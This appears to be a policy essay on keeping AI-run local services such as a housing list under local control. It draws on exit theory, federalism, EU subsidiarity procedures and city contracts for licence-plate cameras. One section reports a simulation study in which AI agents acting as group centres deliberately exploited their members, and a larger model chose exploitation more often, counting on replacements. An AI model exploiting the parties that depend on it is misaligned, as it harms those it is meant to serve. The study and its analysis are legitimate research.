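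A threshold also does little to prevent voluntary delegation. A legislature that admires the ministry's results can usually transfer control of the housing list to it without finding that any town has failed. A ministry that controls the threshold can also raise it until towns fail. A town that meets the threshold is secure only if the legislature has bound itself to respect it and the ministry can't change it alone.

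## Whether the ability to leave restrains the centre

A town that can leave the central system has a protection in addition to any threshold, because the ministry has a reason to treat it well even when no rule requires it. Economists call leaving "exit". How well exit protects a town depends on what the ministry would lose if the town left.

### Residents who leave and towns that leave

Governments have trouble finding out how much people would pay for a public park, because people can enjoy the park whatever they say it is worth to them. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, answered that people reveal which local services they want by choosing where to live, much as shoppers reveal which groceries they want by buying them. Parents may move to a town that spends heavily on schools, and golfers to one with a municipal course. By this reasoning, a city manager who sets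 taxes higher than similar towns do would soon lose their job.

Tiebout's model assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from and don't depend on a local job. It also assumes that one town's services don't affect the next town. Tiebout accepted that moving is costly in practice, and that large spillovers between towns may justify some integration. But *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that not everyone has to be well informed, because a minority who compare towns carefully can create enough competition to benefit everyone.

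The ability to leave does little to protect families who need social housing. They can rarely afford to move, and a residence rule like Havering's would count against them in the next borough. Most of the people a council fears losing will never join its housing list.

Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) contrasted exit, which means leaving, with voice, which means staying and complaining in the hope of improvement. His *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) applied the distinction to governments. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, families who disliked a chief could join a better-run band, and within months the bands might be unrecognisable. Societies of this kind lasted a long time, even though single bands came and went, but they could not withstand centralized societies.

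Exit can also prevent good decisions. Montesquieu hoped that merchants who could move their wealth abroad would force rulers to govern wisely. Hirschman observed that by the twentieth century, owners of capital often used the same threat to block taxes on the rich. Exit gives the most power to those who can leave most easily. It can also reduce dissent among those who stay, as when many would-be reformers emigrated from Europe in the nineteenth century.

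Greater mobility can strengthen the case for centralization. *Oates' Decentralization Theorem with Household Mobility* (Bloch and Zenginobuz, 2011) models two identical districts that set their taxes before residents decide whether to move. As more residents become mobile, the districts compete harder for them and provide less. Under a central government that favours one district, mobility helps because people can move to where the services are. Local provision is therefore better only when mobility is low and spillovers are not too high.

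This result depends on the districts anticipating how residents will respond. If they take their populations as given, as in Tiebout's account, mobility makes no difference. The districts are also identical, so nobody benefits from moving to one that suits them better. *Fiscal Decentralization with Distortionary Taxation* (Brueckner, 2004) adds that benefit. In its simulations, people with different tastes live in separate communities, which pay for services by taxing business investment. Local control does better when tastes differ widely and a higher tax drives away little investment. When investment leaves easily, central control does better however much tastes differ.

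These models all concern residents or businesses leaving a town. A family that moves between towns puts no pressure on a ministry whose system ranks applicants in both. To restrain the ministry, the town itself has to be able to leave.

### What the centre loses

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this kind of exit. The model applies to agents in general, which could be thirty towns that each need an AI system. A town can run its own system or hand control to another town, the centre, which runs one for a group. The group has *m* members, including the centre.

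Running a system costs *κ* per round whatever the size of the group, so each member pays *κ*/*m*. Members that give up control also bear a cost *ℓ*, for instance because some decisions no longer suit them. A town on its own pays *κ*, so joining is worthwhile if *κ*/*m* + *ℓ* is no more than *κ*. Rearranged, this gives the minimum size:

*m* ≥ *κ*/(*κ* − *ℓ*).

If *κ* is 1 and *ℓ* is 0.6, *m* must be at least 2.5, so the smallest worthwhile group has three members. Each member other than the centre then bears a total cost of 0.93 instead of 1. In a group of thirty, that total falls to 0.63, so members prefer larger groups as long as the centre treats them fairly.

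The centre can also exploit its members, taking *d* per round from each member it exploits. For example, the lead town might have the shared engineers fix its own problems at another town's expense. Members can't leave until *L* rounds have passed. An exploited member then notices and leaves with probability *α*. After each round the game continues with probability *δ*, so later gains and losses count for less.

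When one member leaves, the centre's share of the running cost rises from *κ*/*m* to *κ*/(*m* − 1), an increase of *κ*/[*m*(*m* − 1)]. With *κ* at 1, the increase is 0.167 per round in a group of three, 0.024 in a group of seven and about 0.001 in a group of thirty. The centre therefore loses less from each departure as the group grows, even though membership becomes more valuable to the members.

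Exploiting one member for *L* rounds earns the centre *d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)/(1 − *δ*). The extra cost begins only after those rounds, and if nobody replaces the member it lasts for the rest of the game, so the expected loss is *αδ*ᴸ*κ*/[*m*(*m* − 1)(1 − *δ*)]. The threat of exit deters the centre if this loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives the maximum size:

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ*ᴸ/[*d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)].

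Suppose *d* is 0.4, *δ* is 0.99, *L* is 5 and an exploited member always leaves. The centre gains about 1.96 by exploiting one member. It loses about 2.26 when that member leaves a group of seven but only 1.70 in a group of eight, so seven is the largest size at which exit deters the centre. The other rows of the table use a different lock-in or probability of exit.

| Lock-in (*L*) | Probability of exit (*α*) | Limit on *m*(*m* − 1) | Largest accountable group |
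|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 1 | 48.5 | 7 |
| 1 round | 1 | 247.5 | 16 |
| 20 rounds | 1 | 11.2 | 3 |
| 5 rounds | 0.25 | 12.1 | 4 |
| 20 rounds | 0.25 | 2.8 | 2 |

A longer lock-in weakens exit because it gives the centre more time to exploit the member and delays the centre's loss if the member leaves. A probability of 0.25 could mean that a town notices exploitation half the time and leaves half the time it notices. In the last row, the maximum is below the minimum of three, so no group is both worth joining and accountable through exit.

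With the original figures, thirty towns would have to divide into between five and ten groups for the groups to be accountable. A single group of thirty would be too large for the threat of losing one member to restrain the centre. Such a group could still survive, because a member that the centre exploited half the time would lose 0.83 per round, which is less than it would lose by leaving to run its own system.

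The range of group sizes also changes if AI systems become cheaper to run. When *κ* falls from 1 to 0.75, only groups of five or six are both worthwhile and accountable. Once *κ* is no higher than *ℓ*, no town has a reason to join a group. In this model, cheaper AI protects towns by letting them manage alone, but it makes the centres of any remaining groups harder to discipline.

The centre's best strategy in a large group is to exploit some members and keep others. In a group of thirty, it would gain most by exploiting 23 members and keeping six. If it exploited all 29, it would lose more than it gained, because they would all leave and it would have to cover the full running cost. If every member left whenever the centre exploited any of them, the largest accountable group would have 48 members instead of seven.

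All these limits assume that nobody replaces a member who leaves. In a group of three, the centre gains 0.4 per round by exploiting a member and loses only 0.167 per round once a member leaves. If a new member arrives five rounds after the old one leaves, the centre gains overall, even though the exploited member was certain to leave.

### Thirty AI agents

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the model on AI agents that could replace members who left. In each simulation, thirty copies of GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the study's two OpenAI models, played with the original figures. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own payoff and described exploitation neutrally as "alternative treatment". Agents could become centres, resign, join a group or leave one. Exploited members always knew they were being exploited and had to leave at the end of each five-round epoch. They might later regain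 the option of rejoining.

The researchers ran five matched pairs of simulations, each lasting 20 epochs. The first simulation in each pair began with a randomly chosen agent in charge of the other 29. In the second, all 30 agents started out independent, and one volunteer became the first centre that others could join.

| | One centre at the start | Independent agents at the start |
|---|---|---|
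| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Time agents spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Members' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from grouping | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Other members' share | −4.4% | 8.1% |

Every simulation produced several centres at some point, however it began. Of the 200 epochs, 117 were polycentric, meaning that at least two groups had between three and seven members. But the groups never settled, and instead grew to as many as 14 members, lost those they exploited and formed again, rather like the Nambikuara bands. The longest unbroken run of polycentric epochs was ten.

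The figure of 117 makes the outcome look better than it was. Agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of three to seven, and a centre could exploit its members in a group of any size. The table measures gains against what agents would have earned alone. In four of the five simulations that began with one agent in charge of everyone, the centres took more than the whole gain and left the other members collectively worse off than if they had stayed independent. Members were better off in all five simulations that began with independent agents, although the centres still took most of the gain.

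Exit deterred little exploitation even when it was certain. Some centres explained in writing that they expected to recover their numbers, which the rules allowed. The comparison with the larger model, GPT-6 Sol, also suggests that exit was a weak deterrent. Sol saw the situations that Luna agents had faced as centres and chose what it would have done, without seeing Luna's choices. Across 1,988 such decisions, Sol chose to begin exploiting at least one more member in 41.8 per cent and Luna in 31.8 per cent. Sol volunteered to become a centre in 99 per cent of cases and Luna in 97 per cent.

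| Decisions to begin new exploitation | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three to seven | 20.8% | 31.5% |
| Groups of more than seven | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| Simulations that began with one centre | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| Simulations that began with independent agents | 28.1% | 44.3% |

In the 440 cases where only Sol chose exploitation, Luna's written explanations focused mainly on the higher costs that would follow when members left, while Sol's focused on the members who would stay or arrive as replacements. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, but Sol's expectation fit the rules of this game, in which departures were often temporary. If more capable models are better at recognising an empty threat, exit may restrain them less, though a comparison of two models can't establish this. Sol also judged only situations that Luna agents had created, and a population of Sol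 agents might also have behaved differently as members.

The simulations support the idea that replaceable members have weak bargaining power, but a town can't use them to estimate how often a real centre would exploit that weakness. The researchers ran only ten simulations, with one set of figures and one family of models. No voters could remove a centre, and no court could order it to repay what it took. The agents also had no voice in Hirschman's sense. They couldn't complain to a centre or warn one another, so each learned about a centre's conduct only from its own experience.

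### Cities that left a camera network

In a recent American case, some customers who could warn one another have been leaving their supplier, Flock Safety, which sells cameras that automatically read vehicle licence plates. Police in one community can search data from cameras in others, so the size of the network is central to its value, as TechSpot explained. According to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026), police like the cameras because they help solve crimes.

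At first, too few governments left to matter much. *Why some cities are canceling Flock license plate reader contracts*, Stop Flock's summary of an NPR report from February 2026, says that at least 30 cities had cancelled or deactivated the system, while Flock operated in more than 5,000 police agencies. By 22 October, the Institute for Justice (2026) listed 284 local governments that had cancelled or not renewed contracts for licence-plate readers since the start of 2025. The institute, which is suing two cities over the cameras, left out governments that had only paused their systems or changed supplier.

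TechSpot reported that ninety jurisdictions ended contracts with Flock Safety in August, four times as many as in July. On 3 December, The Phoenix Focal's *Flock Safety Cuts 28% of Workforce as Cities Cancel Surveillance Contracts* (2026) reported that the company was laying off more than a quarter of its staff and turning to drones and to new technology to prevent abuse of its cameras. A single city's departure would be unlikely to have this effect.

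Unlike the AI agents, cities could learn from what happened elsewhere. In Menasha, Wisconsin, the police chief told the council that Flock's actions towards other municipalities had greatly reduced his trust in the company. Some departures also led to others. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the city decided not to renew because the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

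The same network effect makes it hard to be among the first to leave. A town that leaves while its neighbours stay loses access to their data, but its departure barely affects them. A shared register of flats adapted for wheelchairs would also discourage towns from leaving, because a town that left could no longer see suitable flats elsewhere.

Some of the 284 departures resulted more from state action than from local choice. Plano, Texas, disabled its cameras after the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding them. Panama City, Florida, ended its contract after the state ruled that the cameras had to be removed from state land beside the roads. The total therefore overstates how much local governments disciplined the company on their own.

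A vote to leave didn't always end the service either. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer*, reported that police departments had unplugged or removed cameras themselves after Flock ignored requests to take them down. The council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused its system in October 2025. According to *Cambridge ends contract for license plate cameras after 'breach of trust'* (2025), the company then installed two more cameras without the city's knowledge, and the city terminated the contract.

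### Terms that keep exit real

Contracts can change several quantities in the delegation model. Shortening the lock-in should come first, because with the figures used above, cutting it from five rounds to one raises the largest accountable group from seven to sixteen. Doubling the probability of exit from 0.25 to 0.5 raises it only from four to five. Some cities could leave Flock quickly. Manvel, Texas, gave 30 days' notice and Midland gave 60. Richmond announced its decision to leave in October 2026, but its contract runs until July 2027.

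A town may accept a longer contract in return for a lower price. It should still be able to leave early, without penalty, if the supplier breaks the agreement, changes the model against the town's wishes or fails an agreed test. It should also be able to stop using the system at once, even if it has to keep paying for a while. Manitowoc, Wisconsin, had its cameras deactivated although its contract ran into 2027.

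Buying several services together can also lock a town in. The police oversight board in Berkeley, California, raised concerns about plans to put licence-plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on one company's platform (Berkeley PAB, 2026). A town that buys its housing list, benefits checks and repair scheduling from one supplier should be able to cancel each separately. Otherwise it may keep a bad housing list to avoid the disruption of replacing all three.

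Exit also depends on finding out that something is wrong. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) describes how Mountain View, California, voted to end its contract after unauthorized access broke the city's trust. A housing contract should give the town a record of everyone who used its data and of every change to the model or its settings, and should let the town rerun old cases at any time. It should also require the supplier to report a breach to all its member towns, because a town that hears only about its own problems is in the same position as the simulated agents.

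The contract should also settle what happens to the town's data. The council in Hutto, Texas, left Flock partly because its police department's data policies did not bind the partner agencies that could see the information. A departing town needs its applicants' files, its criteria and weights, its instructions to the model and its past decisions in a form that another system can read. The supplier and any partners should have to delete their copies by a fixed date. The town's staff should be able to cut the connection themselves, so that the town doesn't have to rely on the supplier to do it.

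None of this helps a town unless it has another system to switch to, such as an open-weight model that it has already tested, and officers who can use it. An annual rehearsal, in which the town ranks a month's applicants without the central system, would show whether it could leave and how long the change would take.

No contract can stop a supplier from finding new customers, so a town shouldn't rely only on the threat of leaving. Compensation can make exploitation unprofitable even when the supplier replaces the town immediately. If exploiting a town earns the supplier 0.4 per round for five rounds, and the town detects this one time in four, a payment of 8 would cancel the expected gain. Unlike leaving, compensation requires a court or arbitrator to enforce it.

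Towns can also agree to leave together. Common renewal dates would help, as would a clause letting every town end its contract if the supplier mistreats any one of them. But towns that the system serves well have little reason to leave for a neighbour's sake, and the supplier can keep them loyal by treating them better than the rest. The towns' threat to leave is credible only if they commit in advance, for instance by agreeing to be bound by a majority vote. Each town would then give up some freedom to decide, and could lose a system it wanted to keep.

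Towns with money and engineers will probably find it easiest to leave. When they go, the poorer towns have to share the running costs among fewer members, and they lose the allies best placed to complain. Central funding should therefore follow a town to whichever system it chooses and cover the cost of switching for towns that can't afford it. The towns that remain still need a voice, including a right to be given reasons and a say in changes to the system.

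A centre that fears losing members may improve its service or make leaving harder. Hirschman gives an example of each from the 1950s and early 1960s, when Ireland and East Germany were losing people to richer neighbours. Ireland adopted a plan to develop its economy, while East Germany built the Berlin Wall. A contract can prohibit the barriers a company might use, such as new exit fees or file formats that no other system can read. But if the centre is a ministry, the legislature can make its system compulsory whatever the contract says, so a town also needs a right to withdraw written into law.

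## Legal restraints on centralization

A right to withdraw, a fixed threshold or a limit on the ministry's powers protects a town only until the legislature repeals it. Federations and the European Union have tried to restrain the centre more firmly with warnings, courts and referendums. Some of these measures have blocked transfers of authority or reversed them, but others have had little effect beyond adding paperwork.

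### Warnings from national parliaments

The Treaty of Lisbon lets national parliaments object to draft European laws. According to the European Parliament, this early warning procedure gives a parliament or chamber eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion explaining why a draft breaches subsidiarity. Each of the 27 member states has two votes, one per chamber if its parliament has two, for a total of 54.

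National parliaments can force reconsideration of a draft European law but cannot block it themselves. Under the "yellow card" procedure, if a third of their votes (18) go against a draft, the institution that proposed it must review it and give reasons for keeping, amending or withdrawing it. For police cooperation and criminal justice, a quarter of the votes is enough. An "orange card" requires a majority of the votes and applies only to the ordinary legislative procedure. If the European Commission, which drafts most European laws, still keeps its proposal after an orange card, it can be rejected by either the Council (the member states' governments), with 55 per cent of its members, or the European Parliament, with a majority of votes cast.

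They have issued three yellow cards.

| Proposal | Objections | Commission's response | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monti II, on strikes and cross-border business (2012) | 12 chambers, 19 votes (18 needed) | Withdrew it | No law |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office (2013) | 14 chambers, 18 votes (14 needed) | Kept it | Twenty states created the office in 2017 without the others |
| Posted workers, sent temporarily to another member state (2016) | 14 chambers, 22 votes (19 needed) | Kept it | Became law in 2018 |

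Even the one withdrawal, of Monti II, is doubtful evidence that the procedure works. The Commission denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity and withdrew it because it didn't expect enough political support. The proposal needed every government's consent, so a single opponent in the Council could have stopped it anyway. The prosecutor's office also needed unanimity, but the treaty lets a smaller group of willing states go ahead, and one did. The rules on posted workers needed only a qualified majority, which outvoted the objectors. In all three cases, the Council's voting rule explains the result at least as well as the card does.

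National parliaments had not triggered a fourth yellow card or any orange card by November 2025, according to a European Parliament resolution (2025). Their objections have also become rarer. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) shows 84 reasoned opinions in 2013 and 14 in 2024, six of them from Sweden. The most contested proposal of 2024, on common rules for company taxation, drew three opinions worth six votes. This was one vote short of the seven at which the Commission has promised a combined reply, and twelve short of a yellow card.

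Parliaments may be objecting less because the Commission now drafts its laws more carefully, or because they have learned how little an objection achieves. A change of Commission in 2024 also reduced the number of new proposals. The Commission reports that several parliaments now prefer to get involved earlier, which makes sense if early conversations influence a draft more than formal objections do.

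The threshold is also hard to reach in the time allowed. Suppose thirty towns have a similar procedure in which ten must object, and each town independently has a 20 per cent chance of objecting before the deadline. Ten or more will object only about 6 per cent of the time. If a later deadline raises each town's chance to 35 per cent, ten or more will object about 64 per cent of the time. The European Parliament has asked for twelve weeks instead of eight. According to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*, the Commission opposes a lower threshold.

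### A court that defers

The Court of Justice has apparently never annulled a European law for breaching subsidiarity. Its judges ask whether the legislature was *entitled to consider*, on the basis of a detailed statement, that the Union could do better than the member states. This standard is much easier to meet than proving that the Union actually could.

In August 2024, the French National Assembly became the first national parliament to bring a subsidiarity case. Sixty of its 577 deputies were enough to start it. They challenged a regulation that shares responsibility for asylum seekers among member states, partly by relocating them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026) summarises the advice that Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta gave the judges in June 2026. She considered only one of the Assembly's five claims to be about subsidiarity,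 the claim that states could handle a mass influx of applicants better than the Union. She advised the Court to reject it, though her advice doesn't bind the judges. The legal scholar Francesco Maiani told Courthouse News that the action was "more theatrical gesture than legal action proper".

Ćapeta's reasoning could help later challengers more than it helped the Assembly. She argued that harmonisation is a means to another goal and should not be the goal itself, and that the institutions should explain case by case why the Union has to act. This partly answers Davies's complaint that the centre can pass the subsidiarity test through its choice of objective. Under such a rule, a ministry could not justify taking over housing lists just to make every town's list the same. It would have to identify a harm that the differences cause, such as families ranking low in two boroughs at once.

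In October 2024, the Court annulled a rule that made lorries in international transport return to their home country every eight weeks. The ground was proportionality, the principle that a measure must not go further than its aim requires. Legislators had added the rule during negotiations and could not produce the basic facts on which they had relied, so the judges never had to decide whether it was too strict. Similarly, a court that would hesitate to compare two AI systems could still strike down a transfer to the ministry because nobody had measured how well the towns were doing.

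### Germany's necessity clause

German judges have gone further. Article 72(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, limits when the federation may legislate on matters it shares with the states. The original version required little more than a need for uniform living conditions. According to *The Subsidiarity Principle in the EU Treaties*, judges treated whether that need existed as a political question, because the federation could draft any law to satisfy the requirement.

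A 1994 constitutional amendment allowed federal legislation only where it was *necessary* in the national interest to secure equivalent living conditions or legal or economic unity. It also let states ask the Federal Constitutional Court to enforce this condition.

The first important test concerned training for nurses who care for the elderly. In *Subsidiarity and Judicial Review in German Federalism*, Rau traces the dispute to the mid-1980s, when fewer people were applying for these jobs while the elderly population grew. The federation passed a law to standardise the training, and Bavaria challenged it. The Federal Constitutional Court announced in *Care for the Elderly Act provisionally not in force* (2001) that it had suspended the law before it could take effect that August.

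In October 2002 the judges ruled that they would decide for themselves whether a federal law was necessary, leaving parliament no discretion beyond their review. Under the strict test they set for this and later cases, the aim of equivalent living conditions would justify a federal law only if conditions in the states had diverged enough to damage the country's social fabric, or were clearly about to. They still upheld most of the nursing law Bavaria had challenged, because common qualifications served economic unity. They struck down only its rules for nursing assistants, which fell outside the federation's powers.

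The Court soon applied that test to federal laws. In 2004 it struck down a reform of university careers that introduced "junior professors", and in 2005 it struck down a federal ban on tuition fees. The states could again decide on fees for themselves. Seven introduced general fees, and all seven later dropped them.

The federation and the states responded in 2006 by amending the constitution again. The necessity test now covers only listed subjects, including public welfare and much of economic law. On other shared subjects, the federation can legislate without proving necessity. In return, the states gained exclusive powers over matters such as prisons and shop opening hours, and a right to deviate from some federal laws. Burkhart (2009) did not expect the reform to change the federal system substantially. 50 Shades of Federalism's *Cooperative Federalism and the Dominant Role of Consensus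 in German Federalism* describes the reform as a rare exception in a system that otherwise moves towards more shared rule and less self-rule.

The clause still works where it applies. In 2015 the Court struck down a federal allowance for parents who didn't use public childcare, because the federation had not shown that a national payment was necessary. Bavaria then introduced its own, which makes this a rare clear case of a legal restraint returning a decision to a lower level.

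This history also shows that a successful restraint can give the government it binds a reason to weaken it. After several defeats, the federation had good reason to renegotiate Article 72(2), and the state governments were willing to trade part of it away. The clause also doesn't protect towns, because it divides powers only between the federation and the states. A German town can't rely on it if its own state takes over the town's housing list.

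### Federal orders to state officials

The United States Constitution doesn't mention subsidiarity, but the Supreme Court's rule against commandeering has a related effect. Under this rule, Congress may not order states to pass laws or order their officials to carry out a federal programme, though it may regulate people and companies directly.

The rule took shape in *New York v. United States* (1992), about a law that pressed states to arrange for the disposal of radioactive waste. The Court allowed Congress to reward states that cooperated, but rejected a provision that made states take ownership of the waste if they failed to regulate as Congress wished. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), a case brought by sheriffs from Montana and Arizona, the Court struck down a requirement that local police chiefs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*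 (2018) struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, and more than thirty states have since allowed it.

One reason for barring Congress from commandeering state and local officials is that voters may punish a sheriff for running a programme that Congress imposed. The rule also makes the federal government pay to carry out its own policies, which discourages some of them.

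AI could weaken this second effect. In 1998, after *Printz*, the federal government opened a computerised system for background checks and no longer needed the sheriffs' compulsory help. A ministry that needs hundreds of local officers to rank applicants depends on towns that can refuse to cooperate. If its AI system can rank everyone from national records, the towns' refusal hinders it much less. A rule against commandeering therefore best protects the work that machines can't yet do, such as meeting the family or inspecting the flat.

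The rule also leaves Congress free to displace state law with its own, within its listed powers, or to offer states money with conditions, as it often has. The Supreme Court limited such conditions in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had threatened to withhold all existing funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, from states that refused to expand it. This funding was more than 10 per cent of a typical state's budget, and the Court considered the threat coercive. In 1987 it had allowed a condition that put less than half of one per cent of South Dakota's budget at risk. Ten states had still not expanded Medicaid in 2025, a choice the ruling preserved.

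None of this stopped the long centralization of American legislation, which the De/Centralisation Dataset records. The Court blocked particular methods, but Congress usually had others. The rule also doesn't stop a state from giving orders to its own towns, because American constitutional law generally treats towns as creations of the state.

### Swiss voters and cantons

Swiss courts cannot strike down federal laws for breaching the constitution, so the cantons, as Swiss states are called, rely mainly on votes for protection. A constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons, which means at least 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. The same rule applies to emergency measures that lack a basis in the constitution and last longer than a year, an unusually direct safeguard against emergency powers outlasting the emergency. For ordinary federal laws, 50,000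 citizens or eight cantons can demand a referendum, which is decided by a simple majority of voters.

In 2003, eleven Swiss cantons demanded a referendum on a federal tax reform that would have reduced their revenue, and voters rejected the reform the next year. The cantons could act together because the reform threatened all of them in the same visible way.

The wider evidence on referendums is mixed. Blankart credits them with keeping Swiss taxes less centralized than German ones, but Stegarescu's comparison across countries suggests the opposite, and Swiss lawmaking moved steadily to the national level. Swiss referendums seem to have protected the cantons' money better than their authority to make rules, perhaps because voters notice a new tax more readily than a technical law. Some Swiss voters may also have wanted the national rules.

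Expiry dates have been a similarly limited restraint. Switzerland's federal income tax and value added tax still depend on temporary powers, which voters last extended in 2018, until 2035. The deadline forces the federal government to ask voters again, and they can refuse or set conditions, but in practice the powers have been permanent. Anyone who gives a ministry temporary control of a housing list should expect it to apply for renewal, and should decide beforehand who may refuse.

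A referendum would protect local control of a housing list less well than it protects local control of taxes, because most voters have a home and would hardly notice a change in how the council ranks people who don't. A vote of the affected councils would be more practical, unless the councils want to give up the task.

### Why a centre would obey

A court has no force of its own to make a central authority obey a ruling, so the authority needs some other reason to comply. Political scientists call a federation self-enforcing if its members and its central authority are all better off respecting the division of powers than violating it.

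William Riker's *Federalism* (1964) describes a federation as a bargain between politicians. Those at the centre want to expand their territory without conquest, and those in the member states accept because they want protection or a share in the gains. Riker thought the party system, much more than the legal text, determined how centralized the federation became. Where national leaders choose the candidates for local office, local politicians have little reason to resist them. The loose organization of American parties helped the states keep their independence. An assessor should find out whether the minister's party controls who may stand for the council, since a councillor who needs the minister's approval is unlikely to take the ministry to court.

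Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast, in *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), model two dangers together: the centre may overreach and take what belongs to the members, and the members may shirk, enjoying the common benefits without doing their share. Guarding against one danger makes the other harder to prevent, because a centre strong enough to punish shirking is also strong enough to abuse its members.

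A much simplified version of this game, with invented numbers, shows the conflict. Suppose a shared AI system is worth 10 per round to each town, and a town's contribution, such as ranking test cases by hand, takes work worth 3. One missing contribution hardly affects the results, so each town is tempted to skip its own. If the centre detects shirking half the time, it needs a fine of at least 6 to deter towns from shirking.

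A town that contributes is 7 better off than it would be alone. The towns agree to pay the centre a fee of 1 each, and to leave together for good if it ever takes more. A dishonest centre could seize the whole 7 from each town once. If the centre values each round at *δ* times the one before, an endless series of fees is worth 1/(1 − *δ*), and the centre keeps its word when

1/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 7, or *δ* ≥ 0.86 approximately.

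But the centre can also impose the fine of 6 on towns that have done nothing wrong. It can then seize 13, so *δ* must be at least about 0.92. The power to fine stops the towns from shirking, but it also makes the centre harder to trust. A centre that gains nothing from an honest arrangement has no reason to preserve it. Raising the fee to 2 gives the centre more to lose, which lowers the required *δ* to about 0.85.

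The example depends on the towns leaving together, because if only the mistreated town leaves, the centre keeps the fees from the rest. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that a constitution helps here because it defines what counts as a violation, so the members can all react to the same event. Thirty towns can agree more easily on whether the ministry changed a weight without the council's consent than on whether it showed "due respect for local priorities".

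Germany's experience only partly fits this account. The federal government obeyed the Constitutional Court even though no state was threatening to leave, presumably because openly defying judges would have lost it votes and authority. A ministry has similar reasons to obey a court, though far fewer where courts aren't respected.

### Several imperfect safeguards

Jenna Bednar's *The Robust Federation* (2009) adds a third danger, that members may push costs onto one another, for example through residence rules that exclude each other's applicants. A federation therefore needs to guard against its centre and idle members, and to protect members from one another, and no single institution is good at all three. Bednar examines four kinds of safeguard: the structure of government (such as a chamber for the states), the voters, the party system and the courts.

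These safeguards differ in which violations they can detect and how severe their penalties can be. A court can rule on a small violation, but losing a case does the centre little harm. Mass withdrawal or a lost election would hurt it far more, but people will go that far only over a blatant violation.

Suppose the ministry gains 4 from a small overreach, such as changing one weight, and 40 from taking over the whole list. A court catches half of all violations and imposes a penalty of 10 each time. The expected penalty is 5, which deters the small violation but not the takeover. The towns would respond to a takeover by leaving, a loss of 100 for the ministry, but they manage to act together only half the time. The expected loss of 50 deters the takeover, but the towns don't punish small changes. Together, the two safeguards deter both violations.

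Threatening to leave over every small change would be risky because the towns could misjudge what they see. If they mistook one honest decision in twenty for a violation, they would break up a useful system after about twenty decisions. Courts can investigate doubtful cases because a mistaken ruling does less damage than a breakup.

One safeguard can also catch violations that another misses. If three safeguards each catch 40 per cent of violations independently, together they will catch 78 per cent. If all three rely on the ministry's own figures, they may miss the same violations and together catch no more than 40 per cent. An auditor, a court and a board of towns are therefore much more useful if each has separate access to the system's records. Adding safeguards also increases false alarms. Three that each independently raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest cases will together flag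 about 14 per cent of them.

The German reform of 2006 shows why independence matters. State governments can bring cases under the necessity clause, but they also vote on constitutional amendments through the Bundesrat. When they agreed to narrow the clause, they weakened a safeguard they could enforce in court. Swiss voters are harder to include in such a bargain.

### Leaving by right

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union gives member states a legal right to withdraw. Britain gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, regaining formal authority. But leaving the whole union is a poor remedy for a dispute about one policy, and the disadvantages of leaving deter states from threatening it over small matters.

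Partial withdrawal is closer to what a town needs. In the 1960s the Canadian government offered to let provinces run certain joint programmes themselves, and only Quebec accepted. The province gave up federal payments, and in exchange its residents still get a 16.5 per cent reduction in basic federal income tax, which leaves Quebec room to raise its own. Quebec has also run its own public pension plan since 1966, while another plan covers the rest of Canada. Workers who move can have contributions to both plans counted, so Quebec could control its own plan without splitting the record of a person's career.

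Quebec had a large population, a distinct language and a government determined to use its powers. A small town has none of these advantages, but Quebec's example still shows which terms make partial withdrawal workable: the money went to whoever ran the service, and the two plans kept exchanging the information people needed.

### Writing an assignment for a housing list

A lawful assignment for AI could combine the provisions below. All the experience with them comes from ordinary laws, taxes and services, so its relevance to AI is a matter of judgement.

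| Provision | Terms for the housing list | Record elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Written list of powers | The council sets the criteria and weights and makes each offer; the ministry may supply a model and set minimum standards | Courts in Germany and the United States have stopped particular laws, but legislation still became more centralized |
| Expiry date | Any power the ministry takes over ends after three years unless the council agrees to renew it | Swiss tax powers had to go back to voters, who renewed them |
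| Independent judge of boundaries | A court, or a panel that the towns and the ministry appoint jointly, can suspend and annul a transfer | Strong in Germany after 2002, weak in the European Union; a joint panel is only a proposal |
| Burden of proof on the centre | The ministry must show that the town misses the minimum and that help would not fix it | Has stopped German laws; the European lorry ruling required evidence on a different principle |
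| Right to withdraw | The town can leave one service and take its data and funding with it | Quebec has done this with pensions and some joint programmes |
| New test after a change of model | A major upgrade by either side reopens the assignment | None; only a proposal |

The list of powers needs the most careful drafting. If a clause gave the town "responsibility for housing", the ministry could still choose the model and write its instructions, leaving the council only to sign the letters. The list should therefore cover the individual offer, the configuration, the model and the rules for its use separately. It should also define violations as acts that can be proved from a log, such as changing a weight without the council's vote, because a judge can check those without understanding how the model reasons.

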